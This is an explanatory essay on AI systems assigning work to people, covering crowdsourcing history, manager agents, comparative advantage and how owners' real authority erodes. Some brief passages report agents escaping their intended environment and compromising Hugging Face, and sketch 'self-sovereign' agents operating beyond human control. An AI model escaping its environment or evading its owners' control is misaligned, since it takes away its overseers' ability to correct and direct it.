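# Will AI systems delegate work to people? The arguments, the evidence and the consequences for labour and organisation

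## What it means for a person or an AI system to delegate work

To delegate is to give another party a task along with some authority over how to do it. A restaurant owner delegates when she asks the head chef to plan a wedding menu, but not when she dictates a recipe line by line. Most discussion of AI at work concerns people delegating to machines, particularly to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a payment card. An AI system can also delegate to people, by working out what needs doing, dividing it up and assigning parts of it to them. Software already does some of this in ride-hailing and logistics. People disagree about how far this practice will go, whether it allocates work well and how it affects the people who are assigned the work.

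*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when users hand tasks to AI agents, defines delegation narrowly, as the transfer of authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which the delegator also assigns responsibility, so that somebody becomes accountable for the outcome. Under this definition, dividing a job into parts is not enough to count as delegation.

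Pressing a button may not count as delegation. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) distinguishes activation, which starts a system that cannot run without an outside command, from delegation, which normally involves a receiver who accepts the function. A person can still delegate to a program, but the act is one-sided. The program gains the power to do the task, but the person keeps the responsibility, which would pass to the receiver if both were people. When software assigns a task to a person, such as a courier, the person can accept or refuse it, but it is unclear whose authority the software was passing on.

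Delegation is distinct from allocation and orchestration. Allocation of work means deciding which tasks to do and who or what does each, as when a dispatcher matches vans to addresses. Orchestration is broader, and covers splitting a goal into tasks, assigning them, tracking progress and joining the results. For example, a site manager orchestrates the building of an extension by dividing it into a sequence of trades, chasing trades that are running late and checking that the wiring fits the plumbing.

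Economists call the party that delegates the principal and the party that acts for it the agent. *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) uses Jensen and Meckling's standard definition from 1976, in which a principal engages somebody to perform a service under a contract that gives the agent some power to decide. Two difficulties follow if the parties want different things and the agent knows more than the principal. Before the contract, the principal cannot easily tell whether the agent has the skill (hidden information). Afterwards, the principal cannot easily see whether the agent is making an effort (hidden action). The terms can be confusing because an "AI agent" is an agent in the economist's sense only while it acts for someone, and it becomes the principal when it hires a person.

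### Four roles inside "the boss"

Everyday talk of "the boss" combines four roles: setting the goal, dividing and assigning the work, carrying it out, and answering for the result. The owner of a small firm may fill all four. When AI systems are involved, different people or systems can easily fill different roles, and much of the disagreement about whether AI will be "in charge" comes from people having different roles in mind.

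Older research tended to measure delegation on a single scale. Engineers have asked how to split tasks between people and machines since the psychologist Paul Fitts took up the question in 1951. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, offered survey respondents four degrees of delegation: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI assists, the AI leads and the person assists, or the AI does everything. Across 100 tasks, respondents most often preferred to have the person lead with AI help, and the average response for any task never reached full automation. An AI system that "leads" on this scale performs the task and asks for confirmation along the way. The scale does not specify who chose the task or who takes the blame if it fails.

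People seem to make these finer distinctions when given the chance. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much an AI system should execute, how closely people should stay involved, how much the system should lead, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. These judgements do not match the four roles exactly, because involvement applies to all of them, but they suggest that someone can welcome an AI system that organises the work and still refuse to let it make the final decisions.

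Three cases show how the roles fall.

Suppose a programmer gives an AI agent the goal of fixing a bug. The agent breaks the work into steps, such as reproducing the fault, finding the cause, changing the code and running the tests, and carries them out. The programmer answers to colleagues for whatever goes into the product. This is plain human-to-AI delegation, though even here the agent, rather than the programmer, divides up the work.

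When a ride-hailing app sends a driver to a passenger, software assigns the work and the driver carries it out. The passenger wants a trip, and the company has set the wider goal, some mix of short waits and revenue. The company and the driver dispute who is responsible. This arrangement is usually called algorithmic management, which means using software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers for an employer or platform.

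Suppose a user asks an AI agent to get a signed contract to a client by Friday. The user has set the goal but hasn't mentioned couriers. The agent concludes that the paper must be physically delivered, finds a courier service, writes the instructions and pays the service to carry the contract. If the contract goes to the wrong address, the client will complain to the user, however the law treats the agent.

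The taxi and courier cases look the same from the outside, because software directs a person in both. They differ in who decided what work was needed. The ride-hailing company decided long ago that drivers would carry passengers, and its software only picks which driver. In the courier case, the agent was the first to decide that the contract called for a courier.

The courier case also shows that delegation can run in both directions within one chain. The user delegates to the agent, which then delegates to a person, so the agent is the user's subordinate and that person's superior. Tomašev and colleagues list three directions (human to AI, AI to AI, and AI to human), and a long job may contain all of them. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies of people working with autonomous systems, also allows for teams in which people and machines delegate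 to each other.

When a person delegates work to an AI system, the system can delegate part of it straight back to a person. Guggenberger and colleagues describe a breast-screening product from the company Vara, in which the software assesses mammograms, automatically handles those it classifies with high certainty and refers the doubtful ones to a radiologist. They distinguish this from the cases studied in research on algorithmic management because either party could do the task. The software can read scans, as the radiologist does, whereas a system that dispatches drivers does not drive.

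Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without much thought. If every person or AI system in a chain of delegation has a wide zone, a small misreading at the top passes down unchallenged, and the person at the bottom receives a clear order to do something that nobody wanted.

### Software that calls on people

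Programs were giving people tasks well before language models. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* traces Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, to the company's struggle at the start of the century to remove tens of thousands of duplicate product pages with software. In its November announcement of the service, Amazon (2005) observed that people usually make the request and the computer does the work, and asked, "What if this process were reversed". The company called the result "Artificial Artificial Intelligence". A few months later, an Amazon vice president, Luis Felipe Cabrera, described the service to developers as computers asking humans to do tasks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Pennies for Web Jobs* (2006).

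That description was technically accurate. The computing magazine ACM Queue explained that an application using the service sends a request and gets back a result, much as in a "remote procedure call", the ordinary way for one program to use another across a network. But the description overstated the computer's control. A human customer (a "requester", in Amazon's language) chose the goal and divided it into tasks, the computer only passed these on, and workers picked the ones they wanted from a public list.

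Researchers soon moved more of the arranging into software. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) described a phone application that let blind people photograph something, ask a question about it aloud and hear answers from Mechanical Turk workers. Because recruiting was slow, the program began looking for workers as soon as a user started to take a picture, and it kept early arrivals busy with old questions until the new one was ready. It also posted up to 64 times as many jobs as it needed, since workers accepted only a fraction of them within minutes. Eleven blind people who used it in daily life waited just over two minutes on average for a first answer, and each question cost about seven cents. Keeping a pool of paid workers on standby cut the wait to under 30 seconds. The answers varied. For example, three workers who were asked what temperature an oven was set to gave 425,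 400 and 450 degrees.

AutoMan, a programming system from the University of Massachusetts, let programs call people as functions. A function is a named operation that a programmer can use without knowing how it works inside. In *AUTOMAN*, Barowy, Curtsinger and colleagues (2012) set out to make a call to a person look the same as a call to a square-root routine. The programmer supplied a multiple-choice question, a budget and, optionally, a confidence level, and the software determined how many workers to ask, what to pay them, how long to wait and whose answers to reject.

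In the AutoMan paper's worked example, workers choose which of five cartoon characters does not belong with the others. If three workers guess at random among five options, the chance that all three agree is 5 × (1/5)³, or 4 percent. That is below the default limit of 5 percent, so AutoMan began with three workers. It offered each of them six cents for 30 seconds of work, based on the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Two workers chose SpongeBob and one chose Kermit. The software posted three more tasks and now required five matching answers out of six, because random guessers would produce at least four matches more than 8 percent of the time. Nobody took one of the new tasks, and after 51 minutes AutoMan posted it again with double the pay and double the time. It had five matching answers an hour and ten minutes after the start. It paid four workers six cents each and one worker twelve,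 for a total of 36 cents. The worker who chose Kermit was not paid and received a notice that gave the correct answer and cited the confidence level as the reason.

AutoMan automates nearly all of the principal's chores in a principal-agent relation. Barowy and colleagues say that workers have a financial incentive to minimise their effort, which is a problem of hidden action. Instead of a supervisor, AutoMan relies on agreement between workers who are strangers to each other. This check is crude because it cannot distinguish a careful worker who sees something the others missed from a careless one. AutoMan assigned the work and controlled its quality, using a procedure that fits on half a page, but it did not set the goal or decide what to ask.

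Mechanical Turk is now gone, after Amazon set its permanent closure for September 30, 2026. Kauffman (2026), who had relied on the platform as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up and that the work was typically underpaid. Krista Pawloski, who started there in 2008, wrote about the aftermath two weeks after the closure in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*. The platform let programmers call on workers as if they were software functions, an abstraction meant to hide that they were people who needed to earn a living.

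Research on information systems had long studied "use", in which a person has a goal and picks up a tool. In 2021 Baird and Maruping, in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*, argued that this no longer fitted systems that can start an action, take on responsibility for an ill-defined task and are not always subordinate to a person. They proposed delegation as the basic relation, running "to and from" the system, so that software could also delegate to people. Svensson and Keller, in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*, set out the parts of this relation. Either party can be the delegator or the proxy, the one who accepts the task. Each has endowments (assets and abilities) and preferences. The delegator appraises the other party, the two distribute rights and responsibilities by simple transfer or by negotiation, and they coordinate during the work. The outcome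 then informs the next appraisal.

A framework that allows delegation in both directions does not show that both occur. Svensson and Keller interviewed 17 students in Sweden who had used ChatGPT, and in some cases GitHub Copilot, for programming assignments. Rights and responsibilities passed only from student to chatbot. The closest the chatbot came to delegating was occasionally asking for clarification. The study is small and describes chatbots that waited for a prompt, but it fairly represents delegation between people and AI systems before agents.

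### Plans that no programmer fixed

In VizWiz and AutoMan, a programmer decided in advance what kind of thing the software could ask of a person and when it would ask, and the software filled in the details. An agent built on a language model can plan the work itself. It can start from a sentence of ordinary English, list the tasks, identify one that needs physical work or a signature, write the request to a person, and change the list if the reply is unsatisfactory. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) describes such systems as ones that plan, track their progress and act on the outside world.

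The difference between current and earlier systems is not sharp. Tomašev and colleagues point out that many systems in which one AI agent hands work to others still follow a hard-coded, tightly constrained procedure, which is closer to AutoMan's loop than to a manager's judgement. How much an agent can delegate also depends on how broad the request is. An agent told to "book the 9:40 train" has almost nothing to divide up, while one told to "organise the conference" has to decide nearly everything, including which people to involve.

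When a request is coarse, the person who set the goal may learn the plan only as it is carried out. *Babysitting AI Agents* counts an agent's departure from the conduct its user expected as a delegation failure, and a user who has never seen the plan can judge the agent only by those expectations. Arora and colleagues propose that developers write down in advance what an agent may take on, with what levels of authority, who oversees it and how control returns to a person. They observe that these decisions now tend to be buried in prompts and configuration files. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* suggests leaving some of them to the user, who could hand over the execution and still name the points at which the agent must stop and ask.

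## The case that AI will assign the work and people will carry it out

Some researchers and AI developers expect AI agents to move from doing single tasks to running whole firms. The agents would plan and assign the work, and people would do whatever still needs a person. Their reasons include the limits of human attention, the ease of copying software, the slow spread of robots and an old trade theory. Most also expect the arrangement to end, because AI systems would eventually give the work to other machines.

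### Human coordinators as the bottleneck

Coordinating work means reading what others have produced, remembering who is waiting for what, and applying a consistent standard. Suppose a manager oversees ten people who each finish one piece of work a day. If new tools let each finish ten, she has a hundred pieces to review each day but reads no faster than before. She can skim, share the reviewing with other managers, or pass some of it to a machine.

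Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, argue that AI should coordinate the work. They start from a 2024 meta-analysis, by Vaccaro and colleagues, of studies in which people worked with AI. Working together tended to help where people were better at the task than the AI, and often hurt where the AI was better. Tang and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the work is divided. Even when the AI is stronger, people usually split up the task, decide when to call on the AI and judge its output, although their attention and memory are limited and their standards drift. The paper proposes letting the AI run the workflow and decide when to call on a person, a decision AutoMan left to the programmer. A trial with 32 people, run on the older model GPT-4o, favoured this arrangement.

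*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version, called a Manager Agent. It turns a loose goal into a graph of tasks that shows which must wait for others, and assigns each task to a person or an AI worker. It can read any task's logs and messages, and redraw the graph when something fails. The person who set the goal keeps general oversight but no longer approves each step. In tests with GPT-5 on 20 simulated workflows, the agents struggled to reach the goal, respect the constraints and finish quickly all at once. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so the result is a poor guide to what a manager agent can do now.

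Software development offers good measurements of the bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21, and by the company's own labels AI had written about 90 percent of them. Across the company, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

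The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Automated review rose from about 19 percent of pull requests to 84 percent. He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes writing code easy.

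This evidence strongly supports the argument's premise but supports its conclusion less well. The company automated the checking of finished work, which is only one part of coordination. The researchers had no data from the company's task tracker, so they could not tell whether AI had also begun to choose what to build. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not cap spending on the tools. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat even though people read less of the code, which helps the case for AI coordinators. But that measure would miss slower damage, such as a growing body of code that nobody on the staff understands.

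Academic publishing may be heading the same way. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) observes that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects that in the long run AI will both write and review the papers.

### Managers that firms can copy

Firms struggle to find good managers and overload the ones they have. A good manager takes decades to train, can direct only so many people (her span of control), and takes much of what she knows with her when she leaves. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, asks what would happen if a firm could copy its best manager as easily as it copies a file.

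Patel uses Google as an example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee some 200,000 employees and depends on summaries that others have filtered. Patel imagines an AI version of Pichai whose copies replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. The copies could set the strategy for every product and review every proposed change to the code. They would send what they learned to a central system, which would then have information about every customer conversation and engineering decision. The firm would pay once to train such a manager, and each extra copy would cost only the computing power to run it.

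Patel argues that copying would also remove the principal-agent problem between layers of management, because every layer would be a copy of one system with one set of aims. A human middle manager, by contrast, may want a bigger department or misjudge what the people above her care about. Patel expects the problem to get worse between shareholders and AI managers, because the managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do today.

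Patel gives only a 25 percent chance that this roughly describes how such firms will work. Copying also spreads mistakes. If the system underestimates how long it takes to fit a boiler, every heating crew in the country gets an impossible schedule at once, whereas 30,000 human managers would make different estimates, and some would be right. Patel relies on profits and losses to correct a firm whose plans drift from reality, but these can take months to show up.

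### Machines that can plan before they can lift

In Patel's firm the workers are AI systems too, since a company that can copy a manager can also copy an engineer. Machines likewise replace Kostakos's reviewers instead of using them as assistants. The case for AI delegating to people therefore depends on there being work that AI cannot do itself, most obviously manual work.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to automate thinking well before it automates physical labour. Offices already keep documents and meeting notes that record how people do desk work, while data about physical tasks is expensive to gather. Developers can also run millions of copies of a capable AI system once they have trained it, whereas building millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design. For a period, AI systems would therefore plan better than people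 while people still did most of the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar call this "AI-directed human labour" and treat it as the first stage of a much larger industrial expansion.

In Davidson and Hadshar's account, manual workers wear sensors, which could be ordinary phones with cameras and microphones. An AI system watches each worker and gives advice in real time. It also uses the recordings to redesign the whole factory's process, and it coordinates scattered crews on a complicated project by changing the plan as they go. Davidson and Hadshar guess that all this could raise physical output about tenfold, a figure they round down from twelve, the product of three factors. Better advice would bring ordinary workers closer to the best ones, for a factor of about two. Better organisation would bring ordinary firms closer to the best firms, for a factor of about three. Another factor of two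 would come from office workers moving into manual jobs once AI had made their desk work unnecessary.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has influenced thinking about AI and growth, described a similar world on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. When thinking is abundant, he said, "hands are actually probably the most scarce thing". An untrained person could wear a headset connected to a smartphone and let an AI coach direct each movement. Shulman pointed out that even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change. If hand movements make up about a tenth of the work people do now, a rich country that moved everyone into supplying them would have ten times as much manual labour.

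Both estimates assume that instructions can substitute for skill, which will be truer of some trades than others. A coach can tell a novice plumber which joint to tighten and when to stop, but part of the plumber's skill is feeling the thread begin to bind. The twofold gain for workers is based on the gap between average and excellent employees within a firm, and some of that gap must come from strength, practice and care, which instructions through a headset cannot supply. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. They expect human adaptability and regulation to determine the pace of change, and they add that higher output might reduce workers' freedom.

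This arrangement already exists on a small scale. Andon Labs sets up shops and cafés for AI agents to run. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the agents make the business decisions and hire people for the physical tasks, and according to *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), one agent has already dismissed an employee. "There's no API for a coffee maker", as the company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, put it, meaning that a program has no interface for operating the machine. He thinks AI could already replace the people who run a vending-machine business, and could do the same at a company like Walmart in about two years and in health care in about five. If AI can run a supermarket chain before robots can stock its shelves, it will direct a very large number of people.

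### Who should do what when AI is better at everything

An AI system would use people for physical tasks it cannot do, but it might also use them for tasks it does better than they do. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, the theory of why two countries trade even when one makes everything more efficiently. The gains from trade depend on how much of one thing each party gives up to produce another.

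Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 100 plans or carry out 50 steps of a job, while a person can make 2 plans or carry out 5 steps. The AI is fifty times as fast at planning and ten times as fast at execution. But the AI gives up only half a step of execution for each plan it makes, while the person gives up two and a half.

| | Plans per hour | Steps per hour | Steps given up per plan |
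|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| AI system | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| AI system with faster execution | 100 | 500 | 5 |

The person should therefore carry out the steps. If she spends an hour on this instead of planning, the pair gains 5 steps and loses 2 plans. The AI can replace the 2 plans by giving up one step, which leaves the pair 4 steps better off.

If the AI's execution speed rises to 500 steps an hour and nothing else changes, the AI gives up 5 steps for every plan it makes. That is twice what the person gives up, so she should do the planning. Each hour she spends planning, she carries out 5 fewer steps but saves the AI from making 2 plans, which frees it to carry out 10 more. The pair gains 5 steps overall, even though she is still fifty times slower than the AI at planning. The switch comes when the AI can carry out 250 steps an hour, because each of them then gives up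 2.5 steps to make a plan.

An AI system without robots can carry out almost no physical work, so it gives up almost nothing by planning, and people should carry out the plans. In programming, AI now writes code very quickly, so the same reasoning can support having people decide what to build and leaving the coding to AI. AI could therefore direct builders while people go on directing AI programmers.

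The example assumes that a person's plans are as good as the AI's. If hers are only half as useful, she gives up 5 steps for the equivalent of one AI plan, the same as the fast AI does, so she no longer has an advantage in planning. The example also leaves out the time it takes to brief a person and check her work. In the first case, the gain of 4 steps is worth just under five minutes of the AI's time, so any supervision that takes longer cancels it out. In the second case, the 5 extra steps are worth only 36 seconds. As AI systems get faster, a person's help is less likely to make up for the time they spend briefing and checking her.

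Shulman makes a related economic argument in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argues that while there are too few chips to use AI for every task, owners will use it where it earns the most per hour. In the United States, the jobs that generate $100 an hour or more are mainly management and technical work, such as law, medicine and engineering. AI would take those jobs first and direct human labourers. It would take over tasks that earn a person $10 an hour later, once there were more chips and robots.

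All of this depends on AI capacity being scarce. In the first example, the AI could do the person's five steps in six minutes. If its owner can rent six more minutes of computing for less than an hour of her wages, the owner has no reason to employ her, whatever the ratios are. The Strategist's *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI* argues that comparative advantage therefore offers little comfort, because a trading nation has limited industrial capacity while AI's capacity is growing by orders of magnitude with investment in data centres. This is a serious objection, but computing power could grow a hundredfold and still be scarce if people found a hundred times as many profitable uses for it. The theory also doesn't show whether a person could live on the wage that keeps her in work.

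### Human executors as a passing stage

Much of the case so far comes from people who do not expect the arrangement to last long. Petersson warns established companies about new rivals "that basically have no humans in them at all". In Davidson and Hadshar's second stage, robots directed by AI replace the human labourers from the first stage. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill go through the same sequence in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. In the imagined history *Looking back from 2041*, management jobs disappear first, leaving many firms with a human board, human employees in jobs that suit people, and almost nobody in between. Cheap general-purpose robots then replace most of the remaining employees in the late 2030s.

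Others see even less of a future for human workers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026) reported in November that Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, thinks almost everyone could become permanently unemployable and superhuman AI could arrive by the end of 2027.

This objection holds that an AI system assigning work has no particular reason to prefer people. It will pick whoever or whatever does the job most cheaply and reliably, and another AI system can work through the night and take instructions without a headset. Software already takes most of the digital tasks on such a list, and robots would take the rest as factories produced them. On this view, AI will assign the work but have few human subordinates.

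How long the stage would last depends heavily on robot production. The world's robot population last doubled in about six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with plenty of AI help but today's physical technology, later doublings would take around a year each. Going from a million capable robots to a billion takes ten doublings, or sixty years at the old pace and ten at the new one. They also expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, which would shorten the ten years to between two and eight. Shulman expects faster growth. He imagines converting the car industry, which by weight of machinery could produce a billion human-sized robots a year, and thinks robots could overtake human arms and legs in less than a year.

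Even so, people who raise this objection accept that AI will assign the work and dispute only who will receive it. A stage of several years would also be long enough for a generation of workers to start their careers under AI managers. And the forecasts of how long it will last cover only the need for human hands, whereas an AI system may have other reasons to call on a person. These reasons, which Tang and colleagues sort into capability, information and authority, would probably fade at different speeds.

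AI's capabilities would include physical work, and some physical jobs would be automated early. Davidson and Hadshar expect the first autonomous robots to specialise in making more robots, because nothing else would pay as well, so jobs in robot factories and their suppliers would be among the first to go. By Shulman's reasoning, poorly paid jobs would be automated last. Unpredictable surroundings should delay automation further, since a robot that can weld the same seam all day may be useless in a flooded basement. The physical jobs that lasted longest would then be poorly paid ones in unpredictable places, such as clearing flooded basements.

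Shulman doubts the prediction that customers will go on wanting human beings for certain services, whatever machines can do. Asked about the claim that nobody will ever want a robot nanny, he describes one that is available around the clock, knows medicine, is just as attentive when the parents leave and has learned from millions of other children. In a society where most people were rich, a parent who insisted on a human nanny would have to pay someone who had little need of the money, and few parents would bother. The Strategist makes a similar argument about caring work, citing the boom in AI counselling as a sign that people value the result more than the carer's empathy. Both arguments suggest that the preference for humans will support fewer jobs than its defenders hope, though neither shows that it will vanish.

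AI systems will probably need people for information longer than for most physical skills. A planning system can be excellent at scheduling and still lack facts that someone has to supply, such as whether a widow wants hymns at the funeral or why the night shift stopped using the back door. But answering a question like this takes a person a few minutes and does not amount to a job.

Authority may last longest, because it rests on law and custom, which engineering does not change. Where the rules require a person to approve a loan or accept responsibility for a bridge, an AI system has to find one, however capable it is. Shulman expects many of these people to become rubber stamps for their AI advisers, and competition to erode rules that hold firms back. Such approvals also make it harder to tell who is delegating to whom. A hospital director who reads the AI's purchase orders and sometimes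 refuses one is still delegating to it, but a director who signs two hundred a day without reading them is carrying out a step in the AI's plan.

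## The case that people will remain the ones who delegate

Many technology companies expect people to keep assigning work while AI agents do more and more of it. A hospital director, for example, would decide what the hospital needs, and a hundred agents would find the suppliers, compare the prices and draw up the orders.

### The "agent boss"

Microsoft gave the view its best-known name in April 2025, when it announced "a new role for everyone: agent boss" in *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025), its study of office work. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft*, the company defines an agent boss as "someone who builds, delegates to, and manages agents", and says every worker will need to think like the chief executive of a start-up that runs on agents. A year later, in its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), Microsoft argued that as agents carry out tasks, people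 get "more room to direct the work, make the calls, and own the outcomes".

Microsoft has a commercial interest in telling office workers that they will be promoted to managing agents. A Microsoft post about the 2026 findings goes on to advertise Agent 365, the company's product for controlling agents.

Software developers have gone furthest towards the role of delegator, and Microsoft describes four ways they work with AI. An author writes the code while AI suggests the next line. An editor asks for a whole feature and decides what to keep. A director writes a specification, hands over the entire task and judges the result. An orchestrator runs several agents at once on a shared list of outstanding work and handles only the exceptions they raise. Microsoft writes that in this last pattern "the human is no longer directing individual tasks". Instead, the orchestrator designs the system, sets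 the policy and decides when to step in.

An orchestrator sets the goal and answers for the result, but agents hand out the tasks, so she is much less involved in the work than most bosses are.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, see much the same role for people. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit*, because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They expect "deciding what is worth doing" to be a key long-term role for people. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had announced a more ambitious automation goal in October 2025, and left open whether the tone had changed for technical or social reasons.

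People can remain the ones who delegate only if five assumptions hold. They have to own the machines and choose their goals, know things the machines don't, be able to check the machines' work, and want the job. Somebody also has to be answerable for the outcome.

### Owners who keep the right to decide

AI agents run on computers that somebody owns or rents, and they spend money from accounts that somebody opened. The owner can change an agent's instructions or switch it off, however skilled it is. The owner's control is the firmest of the five assumptions, but it mostly protects owners. A clerk who directs twenty agents doesn't own them, and she keeps her job only while her employer finds her useful. Owners' control therefore isn't enough to support Microsoft's promise of a role for everyone.

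Owners could also lose control of their AI systems. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has sketched "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and operate beyond human control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The article also says that in August OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Escaping still falls far short of running a self-supporting business. Owners seem more likely to keep all their legal rights but gradually stop using most of them.

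The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how this can happen in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is actual control over the decision. In their model, an owner and a subordinate face several possible projects. Some would be disastrous, so an owner who knows nothing about them does better to choose none than to pick one blindly. Both investigate the projects. The owner learns what they are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e.

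If the owner is informed, she picks the project that suits her best. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes a favourite, and the owner agrees provided that their interests overlap enough for a typical proposal to beat doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore in effect decides when only the subordinate is informed, which has probability (1 − E)e.

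Suppose the owner of a chain of cafés has an AI agent that brings her 100 decisions a week, such as which supplier to drop and which branch needs another barista. On average, she has time to understand ten of them (E = 0.1) and decides those herself. The agent can work out 90% of decisions (e = 0.9), so it settles (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.81 of the total, or 81 decisions, and the other nine wait. She has lost no rights and could refuse any of the 81, but she doesn't know which ones to refuse, and refusing them all would mean losing many good proposals.

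She also has little reason to learn more about her own business, and less as the agent improves. Suppose the agent has an answer in nine cases out of ten, and its choice is worth 80 percent as much to her as her own would be. If she studies one more decision, she gains a fifth of its value when the agent has an answer and all of its value when it doesn't. That averages 28 percent of what she would gain from the same effort without an agent. If the agent has an answer 99 times in 100, and its choices are worth 95 percent as much as hers, the figure drops to about 6 percent.

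Aghion and Tirole list overload as one of the things that give subordinates more real authority, and an agent boss is overloaded by design. But one of their findings favours the owner of an AI system. A human subordinate who expects the owner to overrule him puts less effort into gathering information, so she has a reason to leave good staff alone. An AI agent's effort depends mainly on how much computing the owner pays for, so she can overrule it as often as she likes. She can also reject everything it proposes, and if its proposals harmed her on average, she would stop accepting them and it would lose all its real authority. The power to overrule and reject is useful only to an owner who can tell when things have gone wrong.

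Altman expects people at the top of large organisations to end up in a position like the café owner's. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he thinks chief executives, presidents and top scientists will become unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. They would still hold their offices and the formal authority that comes with them.

### One researcher and dozens of agents

In Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a person set the goal and AI systems assigned the work needed to reach it. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in a paper published in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude worked under one researcher, Tianyi Peng, to rewrite a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every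 step. They took 11 days. The proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records that people wrote one line of the formalization, the statement of the goal. Peng's mathematical guidance consisted of a few remarks about priorities, such as a request to finish one major theorem soon.

The agents organised the rest through a shared chart, which linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others chose their next job from the parts that were ready. They usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which exposed several false ones early. They also estimated how long each part would take, but not always accurately. On the fifth morning they still planned to spend one to three weeks on the rest of that major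 theorem, but they finished it that evening.

Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The chart that solved this came from Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed. So people set the goal and built the system the agents used to divide the work.

In November Anthropic removed both the platform and the researcher's steering. It told one lead agent to divide the problem among 999 helpers, and the team finished in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long, as Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The comparison doesn't cleanly test whether Peng's remarks had mattered, because the agents ran on a different model and people gave them more information at the start, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem and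 47 results from the first proof. But no person had to assign a task once the work was under way.

The choice of goal still affected the result. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year, £1 million grant for his own project to formalise the theorem. He ran the checks on Anthropic's proof and confirmed it, but in his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that mathematically it says essentially nothing new. Almost everyone in the field already believed the theorem. Buzzard had also promised his funder a document that would let people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will produce one. Anthropic's one-line goal covered correctness but not readability, and the agents delivered 13 million lines of code.

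People could also take their tasks from the same kind of chart. Prove2Me now has 186 open projects and accepts human contributors as well as agents, according to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. A mathematician who took on a piece split off by an agent would be doing a task that an AI system had defined.

### What only people know

Peng could state his goal in one line because mathematicians agree on what the theorem says. Few goals are so easy to put into words. A couple who want a new kitchen may not know that they dislike the island until they see the drawings. People who discover what they want by looking at options need to see those options, so they keep a role in setting and revising the goal. This doesn't give them an advantage in arranging the work, such as scheduling the plasterer.

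Who should do what depends partly on local facts. A head nurse draws up the rota knowing that two of her staff quarrel on night shifts and that a third is caring for a sick father. In *AI & Humans*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) advise managers to give experienced people the roles that need context and judgement, and to give AI the tasks that need speed or a lot of work done in parallel. This is management advice rather than a measurement, but OpenAI's researchers seem to follow it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that they hand little of their high-level planning to agents.

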